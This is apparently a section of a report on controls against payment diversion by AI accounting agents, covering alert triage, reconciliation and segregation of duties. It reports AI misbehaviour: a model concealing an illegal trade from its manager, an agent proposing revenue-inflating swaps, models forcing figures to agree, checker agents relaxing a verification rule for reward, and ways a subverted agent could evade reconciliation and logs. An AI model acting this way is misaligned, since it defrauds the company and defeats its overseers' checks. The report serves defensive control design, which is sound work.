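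The researchers instead trained a model on past corrections at SPV, the agency that manages pensions for Swedish government employees. The data covered 131,039 people, and the agency had found errors in 6,538 of their records, or 5 percent. The model estimates the probability that a record is wrong, and auditors choose the minimum probability that triggers a review. The table shows the effect of raising this minimum. The numbers of flagged records are approximate and are calculated from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

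| Minimum probability | Records flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 17,600 | 26% | 70% |
| 20% | 9,300 | 36% | 51% |
| 30% | 3,600 | 53% | 29% |
| 40% | 2,300 | 65% | 23% |
| 50% | 1,600 | 73% | 18% |

This lets auditors match the number of exceptions to their review budget, which is difficult with fixed rules. But they can shorten the list only by missing more errors. The true precision is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the agency had not found every error and some apparent false positives may have been real errors.

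The method would be much less precise if diversions were rare. At the strictest setting in the table, the model wrongly flagged 435 of 124,501 correct records, a false-positive rate of 0.35 percent. With the same false-positive rate and the same 18 percent recall, the company with 100,000 payments would catch three or four diversions and get about 350 false alarms. Precision would fall from 73 percent to 1 percent.

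Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that fraud is usually too rare for their approach. They recommend at least 1,000 labeled errors and an error rate above 1 percent. At 20 diversions a month, the company would need more than four years to collect 1,000, even if it found every one.

Banks face a similar problem when they monitor transactions for money laundering. Their software flags suspicious patterns, and investigators decide whether to report each case to the authorities. The available figures come from industry, not from regulators. A paper published by Swift, the banks' payment-messaging cooperative, puts false positives at roughly 70 to 95 percent of alerts, but notes that the data are hard to collect. Between 2 and 10 percent of alerts lead to a report, and law enforcement finds less than a tenth of those reports immediately useful. These figures imply that fewer than one alert in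 100 produces a report that law enforcement can use right away.

The cost of this work is also uncertain. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report* reports that FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, has said it lacked the information to estimate what banks spend on reviewing alerts. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours per report, while a survey by a bank trade group found 21.41. The group has an interest in a high number, and the survey may cover work that FinCEN's estimate leaves out.

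### 74 alerts about one trader

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet €49 billion on stock indexes. Closing the positions left the bank with a loss of €4.9 billion. Kerviel had hidden his bets by entering fictitious trades that appeared to offset them, then canceling those trades before anyone asked the other party for confirmation.

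Société Générale's *Mission Green* (May 2008) lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, the first in June 2006. The bank's internal inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. One alert concerned a trade due to mature on a Saturday, and another a €7 billion trade with a fictitious counterparty.

Staff mostly followed their procedures in handling these alerts, but the procedures were about clearing up discrepancies. They often did not verify Kerviel's explanations or tell a manager, because the rules did not explicitly require it. One department accepted an email saying a suspicious trade would be canceled. The market-risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed them to recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems. It notified Kerviel and his managers, then made sure the figures returned to normal.

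Kerviel supported his answers with forged emails on seven occasions. In July 2007, an assistant whose job included checking his trades asked him to explain a discrepancy and passed his answer on unchanged. The fraud finally came to light through an alert in January 2008 about the capital the bank had to hold against eight trades with one counterparty. This time, staff investigated and met with Kerviel.

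The fraud was linked to 64 of the 74 alerts about Kerviel, or 86 percent, but this doesn't show the precision of the bank's controls overall, because the inspectors counted only alerts about a trader they already knew was guilty. The same staff handled alerts about everyone else, and *Mission Green* doesn't say how many. If most of those came from ordinary recording errors, as the market-risk team's explanation suggests, it was natural for staff to assume that Kerviel's did too. False alarms may therefore have contributed to the loss even though most of the alerts about Kerviel were justified.

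An accounts-payable agent could exploit the same weakness more easily than a trader, because it can answer every question immediately with an explanation that fits the records it has read. A company should close an alarm only on evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as a call to the supplier at a phone number already on file. Reversing the payment shouldn't be enough to close the alarm. Société Générale had no control over canceled or modified trades, and its inspectors concluded that such a control would probably have exposed the fraud.

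The alerts also came from at least ten kinds of control in several departments. Kerviel varied his fictitious trades, so he rarely had to explain himself repeatedly to the same people. Someone who saw all 74 alerts together would have had much better grounds for suspicion than anyone who saw only a few.

### Adding up weak alarms

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a way to combine alarms automatically. The experiment simulated the computer logs of a large technology company and added attacks to them. Each person, device or program has a risk score r, which starts at zero. A new alarm of weight w changes the score to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Alarms from rules that fire often get less weight. The system alerts an analyst when the score reaches 0.7. Three alarms of weight 0.4 raise the score to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78, so the third one triggers an alert.

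Simple rules that looked at one event at a time detected 73 percent of the attacks, but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When Canale kept only the highest-scoring alarms, with a limit of 100 false positives a day, the same rules detected 1 percent. The combined scores detected 49 percent with at most ten false positives a day. However, the simulation had unusually complete logs, which favors any method that connects them.

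A company would have to adapt the method before using it on payments. Canale's risk scores lose half their value every six hours. The alerts about Kerviel averaged about four a month, so each would usually have faded before the next one arrived. Adding up alarms by agent would also be a problem if one agent makes all 100,000 payments, because its score would include every false alarm in the company and always be high. Adding them up by supplier or receiving account would be more informative.

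### Letting a language model sort the alarms

A company can also have a language model review the alarms first and pass on only those that seem real, a step known as triage. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where *CORTEX* (2025) reports that teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites studies in which nearly 99 percent of alerts were false, and industry reports of 40 to 45 percent. Part of this gap may arise because sources differ on whether an alert is false when a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern that turns out to be harmless.

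In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90 percent of the false positives it reviewed but also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks. At the same error rates, the model would reduce the company's 1,000 false alarms to 100 and its 18 true alarms to between 10 and 12. Precision would rise from 1.8 percent to about 10 percent, but the whole system would catch only 50 to 62 percent of diversions, down from 90 percent.

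Whether the model's triage helps depends on how many alarms staff can review. Staff who can review 150 items would find two or three diversions by picking at random from the original list. With the shorter list, they could review every item and find all 10 to 12 remaining diversions. The triage would help this company considerably, even though it discards a third or more of the true alarms. A company with enough staff to review all 1,018 alarms would be worse off with it.

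*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how models come to dismiss real attacks. The researchers gave 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from an attack, to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss each alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organizing its work, and even with the best one, the model dismissed 40 percent of the attack alerts.

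The model often took an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one approach, it dismissed 99 percent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30 percent when at least one search found something. This would be a serious mistake in accounts payable, where the lack of a supplier's notice about a new bank account is a reason to investigate the payment.

Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones. In another, it corrected 25 and reversed 132.

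Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on. With the same underlying model, this system missed only 3 percent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0 percent that came from the attack.

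These results may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The alerts were also unusually easy to separate. Two rules about web-server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Without using a language model, someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and missed only 2 percent of the attack alerts, with no false positives.

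Newer models may need less help. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 security alerts, half of them real attacks. In a second set of 35 alerts, it recognized four of the five attacks. It didn't escalate any of the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, though its true error rate on harmless alerts could still be as high as about 4 percent. Even at that rate, it would reduce 1,000 false alarms to 40. But the two sets contained only 55 attacks, too few to reliably estimate how often it would dismiss an unusual one.

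The test closest to accounts payable involves money-laundering alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) used mainly synthetic alerts based on data from a Danish bank.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Machine-learning model of the transaction network | 46% | 71% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence and checks | 53% | 75% |

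Again, a language model working alone removed false positives but missed more real cases. It did much better when software retrieved the relevant policies, customer details and transactions, and then verified the model's citations and figures. The software also changed or removed key facts to check whether the model's conclusion changed as it should. The machine-learning model of the transaction network came close to the best result, so most of the improvement over fixed rules did not require a language model.

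Language models also invent reasons, an error that fixed rules can't make. When the model worked alone, 38 percent of the evidence it cited didn't exist, compared with 2 percent when retrieval and checks were added. At Société Générale, staff closed alerts because they accepted the trader's false explanations. A triage model could supply a false explanation itself, even if the agent under review had said nothing.

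The most useful safeguard is to decide beforehand which alerts the model may close. In Canale's complete system, alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only when it was at least 90 percent confident. About 80 percent of the attacks the system detected reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. In the first three simulations, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and the system found 61 percent of all attacks with about six false positives a day. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks and the system found 57 percent.

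The system found only 17 percent of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. An accounts-payable version could have the same weakness, because companies would have to tune it on diversions they already know about.

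## Whether reconciliation exposes a false record

A reconciliation needs no examples of past diversions, because it only tests whether two records of the same event agree. It can catch a diverted payment that looks ordinary, as long as one record shows where the money should have gone.

### Matching a ledger to a bank statement

Reconciliation starts with a key, a piece of data that appears in both records and identifies a transaction. PyStatsV1, a set of teaching materials with a chapter on reconciliation, uses the transaction ID when both records have one. Otherwise it matches on the amount, the description and a window of dates.

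Amounts and dates in the ledger often differ slightly from those in the bank's records, so the company sets tolerances. It might allow a few cents for rounding and three days between dates. Wide tolerances create false matches. At a company that sends about 5,000 payments a day, a rule that accepts any withdrawal within $50 and a week of the ledger entry could match a false entry to an unrelated payment.

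The next step is to allow for timing. Suppose the ledger shows $612,400 in cash at the end of the month, while the bank statement shows $655,250. Three items explain the difference of $42,850:

- The ledger includes a payment of $51,300 that has not yet left the bank.
- The ledger includes a customer's deposit of $8,400 that has not yet reached the bank.
- The bank charged a $50 fee that nobody has posted.

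After these adjustments, both records come to $612,350.

The clerk then ages the open items, which means sorting them by how long they have gone without a match. A payment that is two days old probably needs time to clear. If it is still open after 30 days, it may never have been made. An agent could defeat this test by canceling a false entry each month and posting it again with a new date, much as Kerviel replaced his fictitious trades. Counting an item's age from the first entry for the same invoice makes this harder.

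Finally, someone has to explain every remaining difference, and a dishonest explanation can undo the earlier steps. Someone hiding a shortage can invent an adjusting item or alter a figure until the totals agree. ACFE's 2026 study of fraud by people found forced or altered reconciliations in 7 percent of cases, while reconciliation was the first to detect the fraud in 5 percent.

### The pump payment, check by check

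Suppose the factory ordered and received its 40 pumps, the supplier sent a genuine invoice, and the agent paid the $48,200 into a thief's account.

The three-way match passes because the order, the goods receipt and the invoice all show 40 pumps, and the order and invoice both show a price of $1,205. None of these documents is false, and the match does not check which account receives the money.

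The supplier-file check compares the account number on the payment with the one in the supplier master file. If the agent changed the number only on this payment, the two numbers differ and the check fails. If the agent edited the master file first, the payment and the file both contain the thief's number and the check passes.

The bank reconciliation passes whether the payment went to the right account or the wrong one, because the ledger and the bank statement both show $48,200 leaving the cash account with the same reference. Adding the receiving account to the matching key helps only if the company has a correct account number to compare it with. Some banks also combine a batch of payments into one withdrawal, and the total for a batch of 60 stays the same when one payment goes to the wrong account.

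Two other comparisons do better. One uses a protected list of confirmed supplier accounts, which the agent cannot edit. The other uses the supplier's statement of account, which lists the invoices the supplier considers unpaid. The table shows the results for three ways of diverting the money. In the third, a clerk believes a false email about a change of bank and updates both the master file and the protected list.

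| Records compared | Agent changes this payment only | Agent edits the master file first | Clerk updates both lists after a false email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, goods receipt and invoice | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Payment and supplier master file | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Ledger and bank statement | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Payment and protected list | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Ledger and supplier's statement | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

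Only the supplier's statement conflicts with the record in all three cases, because the supplier never received the money. But it may arrive weeks after the payment, when the money is hard to recover. The protected list catches fewer diversions, but it can stop a payment before it goes out.

### A record the agent cannot write or influence

A reconciliation can expose a subverted agent only if the agent can neither write nor influence the second record. Access rights can prevent the agent from writing to the record, but influence is harder to rule out. In the table's last case, the agent may have no right to edit either list, but it could forward the false email to the clerk with a note saying it had already verified the new number. The clerk's update would then create a record that matches the diversion.

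The agent may also prepare the copy of the bank statement that the company uses. If the agent downloads the statement and converts it into a spreadsheet, the company is comparing the ledger with the agent's version. Reconciliation software should collect the statement directly from the bank. A goods receipt has the same weakness if the agent fills it in from the supplier's delivery notice and nobody counts the goods.

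Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, apply the same principle to agents that trade securities. Their survey, published in November, grades evidence as an auditor would, from the agent's own account up to confirmation by outsiders:

- the agent's stated reasoning and confidence
- internal records, such as logs of orders and tool calls
- re-performance, which means repeating the work
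- inspection of the model's internal workings
- external confirmation, such as a broker's records

On this scale, a record that the agent can rewrite counts only as the agent's own account, however detailed it is. At every stage of the agent's work, the researchers want at least one source that the agent does not control, and they treat its explanations as claims to test. In their fictional example, an agent's books show 3,000 Nvidia shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The agent had placed two orders, for 2,000 and 1,000 shares, and the broker had filled only 800 shares of the second.

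At the factory, the agent's note that it confirmed a supplier's new bank account by telephone would be a claim of this kind. The phone company's records could show whether a call took place and to which number, but not whether the supplier confirmed the account.

There is good reason to distrust the agent's explanations. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, act as a stock trader, pressured it to perform and gave it inside information. It made the illegal trade most of the time, and it usually concealed its motive when reporting to its manager. Re-performance also has limits. In another experiment they cite, leading models given identical inputs repeated their decisions only 50 to 96 percent of the time, so a different answer on a second run doesn't prove that the first record was false.

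The researchers also propose a design for auditing agents. Ordinary software would keep the records, rerun decisions and carry out the reconciliations. A language model from a different family than the trading agent's would read the results and draft findings, each citing the records it relies on. The model could not change those records, and a person would approve its findings. The strongest part of the proposal is that no language model performs the comparison.

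The proposal has no measured detection rate. Ren and colleagues suggest tests for it but haven't run them. They also found no study that planted errors in an agent's books and then reconciled the books with a broker's or blockchain's records.

### Log records that disappear

A company can also reconcile its payments with the log of the agent's tool calls. Each payment should have a matching call, and a payment without one may have bypassed the logged tools. This works only if the log is complete.

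*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that a log could lose records without anyone tampering with it. The system wrote each decision and action to a shared file. The log was complete when the system handled one case at a time. When two processes wrote at once, 9.66 percent of the records disappeared, and the loss rose to 21.93 percent with four processes and 31.32 percent with eight.

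If a company that makes 100,000 payments a month lost records at the two-writer rate, about 9,700 of those payments would have no matching call. An agent that made 20 payments outside the logged tools could hide them among these gaps. The company would have to investigate thousands of gaps to find them, and would more likely start ignoring the gaps.

Jing fixed the problem with a lock that lets only one process write at a time. Losses fell to zero with up to eight writers in five repetitions, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The test also produced 12 damaged lines, and the log-reading software skipped such lines without a warning, so a company has to count them separately.

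These losses came from one system on one computer, so they don't predict the rate elsewhere. Many databases already prevent this kind of collision. A company can easily check its own log by numbering the records in sequence and comparing the count of logged payments with the count the bank reports.

### When an AI agent keeps the books

A company may also ask an agent to reconcile the books, or let it correct the differences a reconciliation finds. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could prepare accounts from source documents. Each task gave a model a fictional company's invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers for a month, quarter or year. The model had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the final balance sheet, a summary of what the company owns and owes.

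The researchers checked whether the balance sheet the model reported was correct on 480 tasks. They also used ordinary software to add up the model's journal entries and checked whether the resulting balance sheet was correct. The last column compares the number of entries each model wrote with the number it should have written.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet from its entries correct | Entries written, as share of expected number |
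|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Four models often wrote entries that added up to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. Reconciling the entries with the balance sheet would catch that mistake. It would catch far fewer of GPT-5's errors, because its balance sheets generally agreed with its entries but were wrong more than half the time. Grok-4.3's balance sheets were also fairly consistent with its entries, partly because both omitted the same transactions. Agreement between two records produced by the same agent is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

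Many entries also cited the wrong documents. In a smaller test of Gemini 3 Flash, this was true of 52 percent of the entries with the correct accounts and amount. A stronger instruction about citations lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points. At the factory, an auditor checking the $48,200 entry might follow such a citation to the invoice for another delivery and conclude that the entry was false.

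Tumpati and colleagues also tested the effect of showing a model where its figures disagree. Software compared the reported balance sheet with the one implied by the entries and gave the model the differences, but not the right answers. With one chance to revise, the three models tested raised their share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictions between documents. In some tasks, the documents could not all be true, and the correct response was to flag the problem and produce no balance sheet. The share of these contradictions that the models identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers say the feedback pushed the models toward making the figures agree. With only 23 such tasks, the drop for Gemini 3 Flash could be chance, but it grew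 to 22 points after a second round of feedback.

If a company tells an agent to clear every difference by the end of the month, even an honest agent might post an adjustment that hides the evidence of another agent's diversion. The company can avoid this by letting the agent propose explanations while a person, or software with fixed rules, decides whether to post the adjustment.

Without the feedback, the models caught some contradictions much more reliably than others. Across all six, they identified 98 percent of bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the listed transactions and 68 percent of cases in which two incompatible transactions shared a reference. They identified 60 percent of invoices whose totals did not add up and 23 percent of tax credits that the supplier's documents did not support. Fixed rules could check most invoice totals and repeated references, so a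 company has little reason to leave those tests to a model.

### Errors that build up

FinBalance tests one period at a time, but in real bookkeeping, mistakes carry over into the next month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, a test by the New York research team Penrose Labs. It compared the models' books with a human accountant's, using a year of records from a real software company. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars.

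The models sometimes recorded transactions before interpreting the source data correctly, then had trouble correcting the mistakes. Eventually they stopped making corrections, which led to more errors. The $48,200 diversion would be less than a tenth of the final discrepancy. A reconciliation might still show that the books were wrong, but an auditor would have to resolve many unintentional errors to find the diversion.

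Newer models still make many errors on hard tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set at fictional companies, including 61 reconciliations. Accountants wrote criteria for each task, such as stating a particular amount or finding a particular error. On the reconciliations, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4 percent of the criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol met 55.3 percent, and the weakest model met 28.5 percent.

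The models did worse on consistency. Each tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. On 58 percent of the tasks, no model ever produced a perfect result. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly, so routine bank matching is probably easier, and models have improved since the July test. A company that wants an agent to do reconciliations should still run it several times on the same records, because one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

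### Transactions that agree with every record

One reconciliation in APEX-Accounting shows how two records can agree because both leave out the same thing. A law firm paid contract attorneys $23,500 for work on a client's case and recorded the amount as an ordinary expense, when it should have recorded it as an advance on the client's behalf.

Muse Spark 1.1, one of the models tested, compared the firm's list of client advances with the matching ledger account. Both showed a balance of zero, so the model reported that they reconciled. It proposed only to relabel three smaller items totaling $2,950. According to Benchek and colleagues, the model found the attorneys' bills but never opened the document explaining how the firm should treat them. It then took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting.

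A transaction can also be recorded correctly everywhere even though the company should never have made it. The inflated trades between CoffeeBench's two simulated coffee roasters are an example. In one run, a GPT-6 Astra agent proposed such a swap on the first day, explaining that its board looked only at revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ran the other roaster with the same revenue target, declined.

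Sugiura and colleagues explain why the books still balance when both roasters accept the proposed terms. Each roaster records revenue when it delivers its coffee, and records the coffee it buys as inventory at the inflated price. One firm's sale therefore matches the other's purchase, and both match a real delivery. The terms also gave each roaster 90 days to pay, so a bank reconciliation might have no payment to examine for three months.

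The other roaster's records come from outside the company, but they offer no protection because that roaster took part in the scheme. Similarly, a supplier's statement would expose a payment diverted from an honest supplier, but it would not expose an inflated price that the supplier had arranged with the agent, because the supplier would confirm the full amount.

Theodoro and Theodoro's test of Brazilian company books included similar problems. For most of the defects it planted, the software recalculated the later records so that the books stayed consistent. An owner's personal expense, for example, would carry through correctly from the journal to the financial statements, so comparing those records could not reveal that the company should not have paid for it.

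AI auditors might judge such expenses better than fixed rules, but the evidence is weak. In the first experiment, the better of two AI auditors found 58 percent of the defects that required judgment, and the rules found none. However, in most of the runs the researchers later examined, the auditor had read a file containing information about the planted defects. In a later experiment, an agent without that information found 20 of 45 defects the researchers had described in unfamiliar words, while a rule written for the new wording found all 45.

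At the factory, a hidden instruction might lead the purchasing agent to order 40 pumps that nobody needs, from a real supplier that charges too much. The supplier delivers them, the warehouse counts them and the company pays the right account. The order, receipt, invoice, ledger, bank statement and supplier's statement all agree. The company could detect the problem by comparing the order with its production schedule and with quotes from other suppliers, provided the agent did not prepare those as well.

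## Whether segregation of duties holds when agents do both jobs

A reconciliation compares two records, and it works only if the agent making the payment cannot write the second one. Segregation of duties provides that protection by giving the records to different parties. When AI agents do both jobs, they may not be fully separate even if they have separate logins.

### Two scans against one table

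Monitoring software starts from a table of duties that no one party should combine. A short table for the pump factory might look like this:

| Duty | Conflicting duty | What a party with both could do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the supplier master file | Release payments | Send a supplier's money to another account |
| Create purchase orders | Record goods receipts | Make the company pay for goods that never arrived |
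| Post journal entries | Reconcile the bank account | Hide a false entry |
| Change approval routes or agents' instructions | Request payments | Get its own request approved |

The last row is newer than the others. According to BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, the power to configure workflows, change approval paths, modify tolerance settings or build bots can weaken controls as much as a traditional conflict does. For example, someone who raises the price tolerance in the three-way match from 1 to 5 percent has in effect approved overcharges of up to 5 percent.

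The software then runs two scans. An access scan reports any login whose rights cover both duties listed in a row. It can find a conflict before anyone exploits it, but it also reports many people who never use the rights they hold.

A transaction scan checks who did what, so it reports any party that performed both duties in a row, even if a manager granted the extra access on Monday and removed it on Friday. An annual access review would miss that. BDO considers annual reviews important but insufficient, because role changes, system updates and temporary access can create conflicts between reviews.

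The results of the transaction scan depend on how the software groups the records. If it groups them by invoice number, it will miss a change of bank details in March that diverted the pump payment in April, because the change has no invoice number. Grouping by supplier and looking back several months would connect the change to the payment.

Some conflicts are unavoidable, for instance at a company with one bookkeeper. BDO recommends ranking conflicts by their size, fraud risk, transaction volume and effect on operations. Where full separation is impractical, it recommends other safeguards, such as independent review.

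### A conflict that no single system records

Suppose the factory uses an orchestrating agent that assigns work to three others, an arrangement similar to one KPMG describes. Joining the records of three systems produces this history for the pump supplier:

| Action | System | Login | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the bank details | Supplier database | Agent A | Orchestrating agent |
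| Matched the invoice | Accounting software | Agent B | Orchestrating agent |
| Released $48,200 | Payment software | Agent C | Orchestrating agent |

Each system's access scan finds nothing wrong, because each agent has only one duty. A transaction scan that compares logins finds nothing either. The conflict appears only when the auditor joins the records and looks at the last column, which shows that one agent directed both the change of bank details and the payment. A hidden instruction that reached the orchestrating agent could divert the money without any of the other three agents exceeding its rights.

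PwC's example of excessive sales commissions had the same gap between systems. Acciarri and Sullivan therefore recommend testing the combined actions of all the agents in a chain. The test requires a separate identity for each agent and a record of who instructed it. Jing cites a similar warning from an industry analysis that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

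Even without an orchestrating agent, it is unclear whether two agents count as two parties if they share an operator, a source of evidence or a model.

A shared operator is the easiest problem to deal with. If one administrator can rewrite the instructions of both the requesting agent and the approving agent, that administrator controls both duties, and the company should count the agents as one party. The access scan can find this if it checks who can edit each agent's instructions, tools and approval routes.

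Shared evidence is harder to spot, because two agents with different operators may still rely on the same invoice. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a study of payment approval, found that checkers that read the same record tend to fail together, and that separate records therefore matter more than the number of checkers.

### Collusion needs an agreement, but shared error does not

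Segregation of duties has always been vulnerable to people who work together. ACFE's 2026 study of fraud by people shows how common this is:

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

In manufacturing, 63 percent of cases involved collusion. ACFE suggests that losses rise with the number of perpetrators partly because a group can bypass controls more easily. But a large scheme may also need more people, so the table does not show how much collusion itself added to the losses. Losses were larger when the accomplice was an outsider. The median was $240,000 in cases involving a vendor, compared with $200,000 in cases involving another employee.

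Segregation of duties relies on collusion being difficult to arrange. A dishonest clerk has to find a willing colleague, risk being refused or reported to management, and share the money.

Segregation of duties can fail without collusion when two agents have the same weakness. If the paying agent and the approving agent would both accept the same false document, the payment goes through even if they never communicate. A monitor would find no plan or messages between them.

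### How much a second model adds

Suppose the paying agent and the approving agent each miss 10 percent of diverted payments. If their errors are unrelated, 1 percent of diverted payments get past both. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, that share is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At a correlation of 1, both agents miss the same 10 percent, so the second catches nothing that the first missed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how far AI judges' errors overlapped when they chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Although they come from different companies, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

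At that correlation, about 6 percent of diversions in the example would get past both agents. The approving agent would catch 40 percent of the diversions that the paying agent missed, compared with 90 percent if their errors were unrelated.

A weaker checker with different errors could be more useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of smaller models with publicly available weights. The smaller models were wrong about 34 percent of the time. If such a model missed 34 percent of diversions, about 4.4 percent of diversions would get past both it and the paying agent, fewer than with the stronger checker. The weaker checker would probably reject many more legitimate payments. The researchers did not test any of these models on invoices.

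Buying agents from different companies gives only limited protection, because their models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

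Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated the number of independent votes a panel is equivalent to as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

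Many of the questions in Kohli's main test, which were about whether one sentence followed from another, were ones on which people disagree, so routine invoices should produce fewer errors. The formula also measures how much independent information a panel provides, not how accurate its majority is. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three leading models together were worth only 1.4 independent votes, but their majority was right more often than that of a more varied panel of 11.

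A model may also be lenient toward work that resembles its own. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found a clear difference between outputs that a judge recognized as its own and those it did not. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that early studies confused bias with quality, since a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer to a weak model's.

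### Agents that stop checking each other

Two agents can also start out checking each other properly and gradually stop. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two copies of Qwen3.6-27B in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed. The agents worked together for ten rounds and remembered the earlier ones. In each round, each agent completed a task, such as analyzing code, then decided whether to accept the other's work.

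The rule allowed an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. The logs typically ran from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but each agent could send only about 1,000 characters per round, so an agent could follow the rule only by rejecting.

The feedback after each round rewarded the agents for accepting work without the log, contrary to the rule. A verdict earned ten points if it matched the true quality of the work, and about 87 percent of the work was correct, so accepting work without the log earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting it earned 1.3. The agents began to reinterpret the rule in their private notes, and their verdicts changed to match. Neither agent accepted work without the log in the first round, but across all ten rounds both did so 65 percent of the time.

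Luo and colleagues call this collusion, though it needs no explicit agreement and the agents had no goal of letting bad work through. Ten untrained models did the same in 14 to 85 percent of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on its own tasks but still did this in 82 percent of rounds, so a more capable model is not necessarily a stricter checker.

An approving agent in accounts payable would have an even stronger incentive to approve everything. At the company where 99,980 of 100,000 monthly payments are legitimate, approving every payment would be right 99.98 percent of the time.

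Penalizing bad approvals does not easily solve this. Suppose a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and accepting bad work carries an extra penalty. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence is still the better strategy unless the extra penalty is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p), where p is the share of work that is correct. That minimum is about 11 points for the agents in the game and nearly 10,000 for the company's payments.

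The training method PROVE rewards an agent for basing its verdicts on evidence. When the agent has the complete log, it gains a point for a right verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. Without the log, it loses a point for accepting and gets nothing for rejecting. PROVE also rewards each agent for doing its own task correctly, so that learning to check does not make it worse at that task.

After training, both agents accepted work without the log in 1 percent of rounds. Their accuracy on their own tasks did not detectably change (87.0 percent before training and 86.5 percent after). In a version of the game where the full log could get through, they accepted the work 92 percent of the time after receiving it, the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. When paired with an untrained partner, trained agents accepted work without the log in 8.5 percent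 of their verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for untrained agents.

This is good evidence that training can stop agents from relaxing a known rule, but it comes from pairs of agents in one game, tested on ten sequences of tasks. The method also needs software that can confirm the evidence arrived. A company could confirm that an approving agent had received the order and goods receipt for the pumps, but it would be harder to check whether the agent had enough evidence that an expense was reasonable. Luo and colleagues did not test agents that deliberately submitted false evidence.

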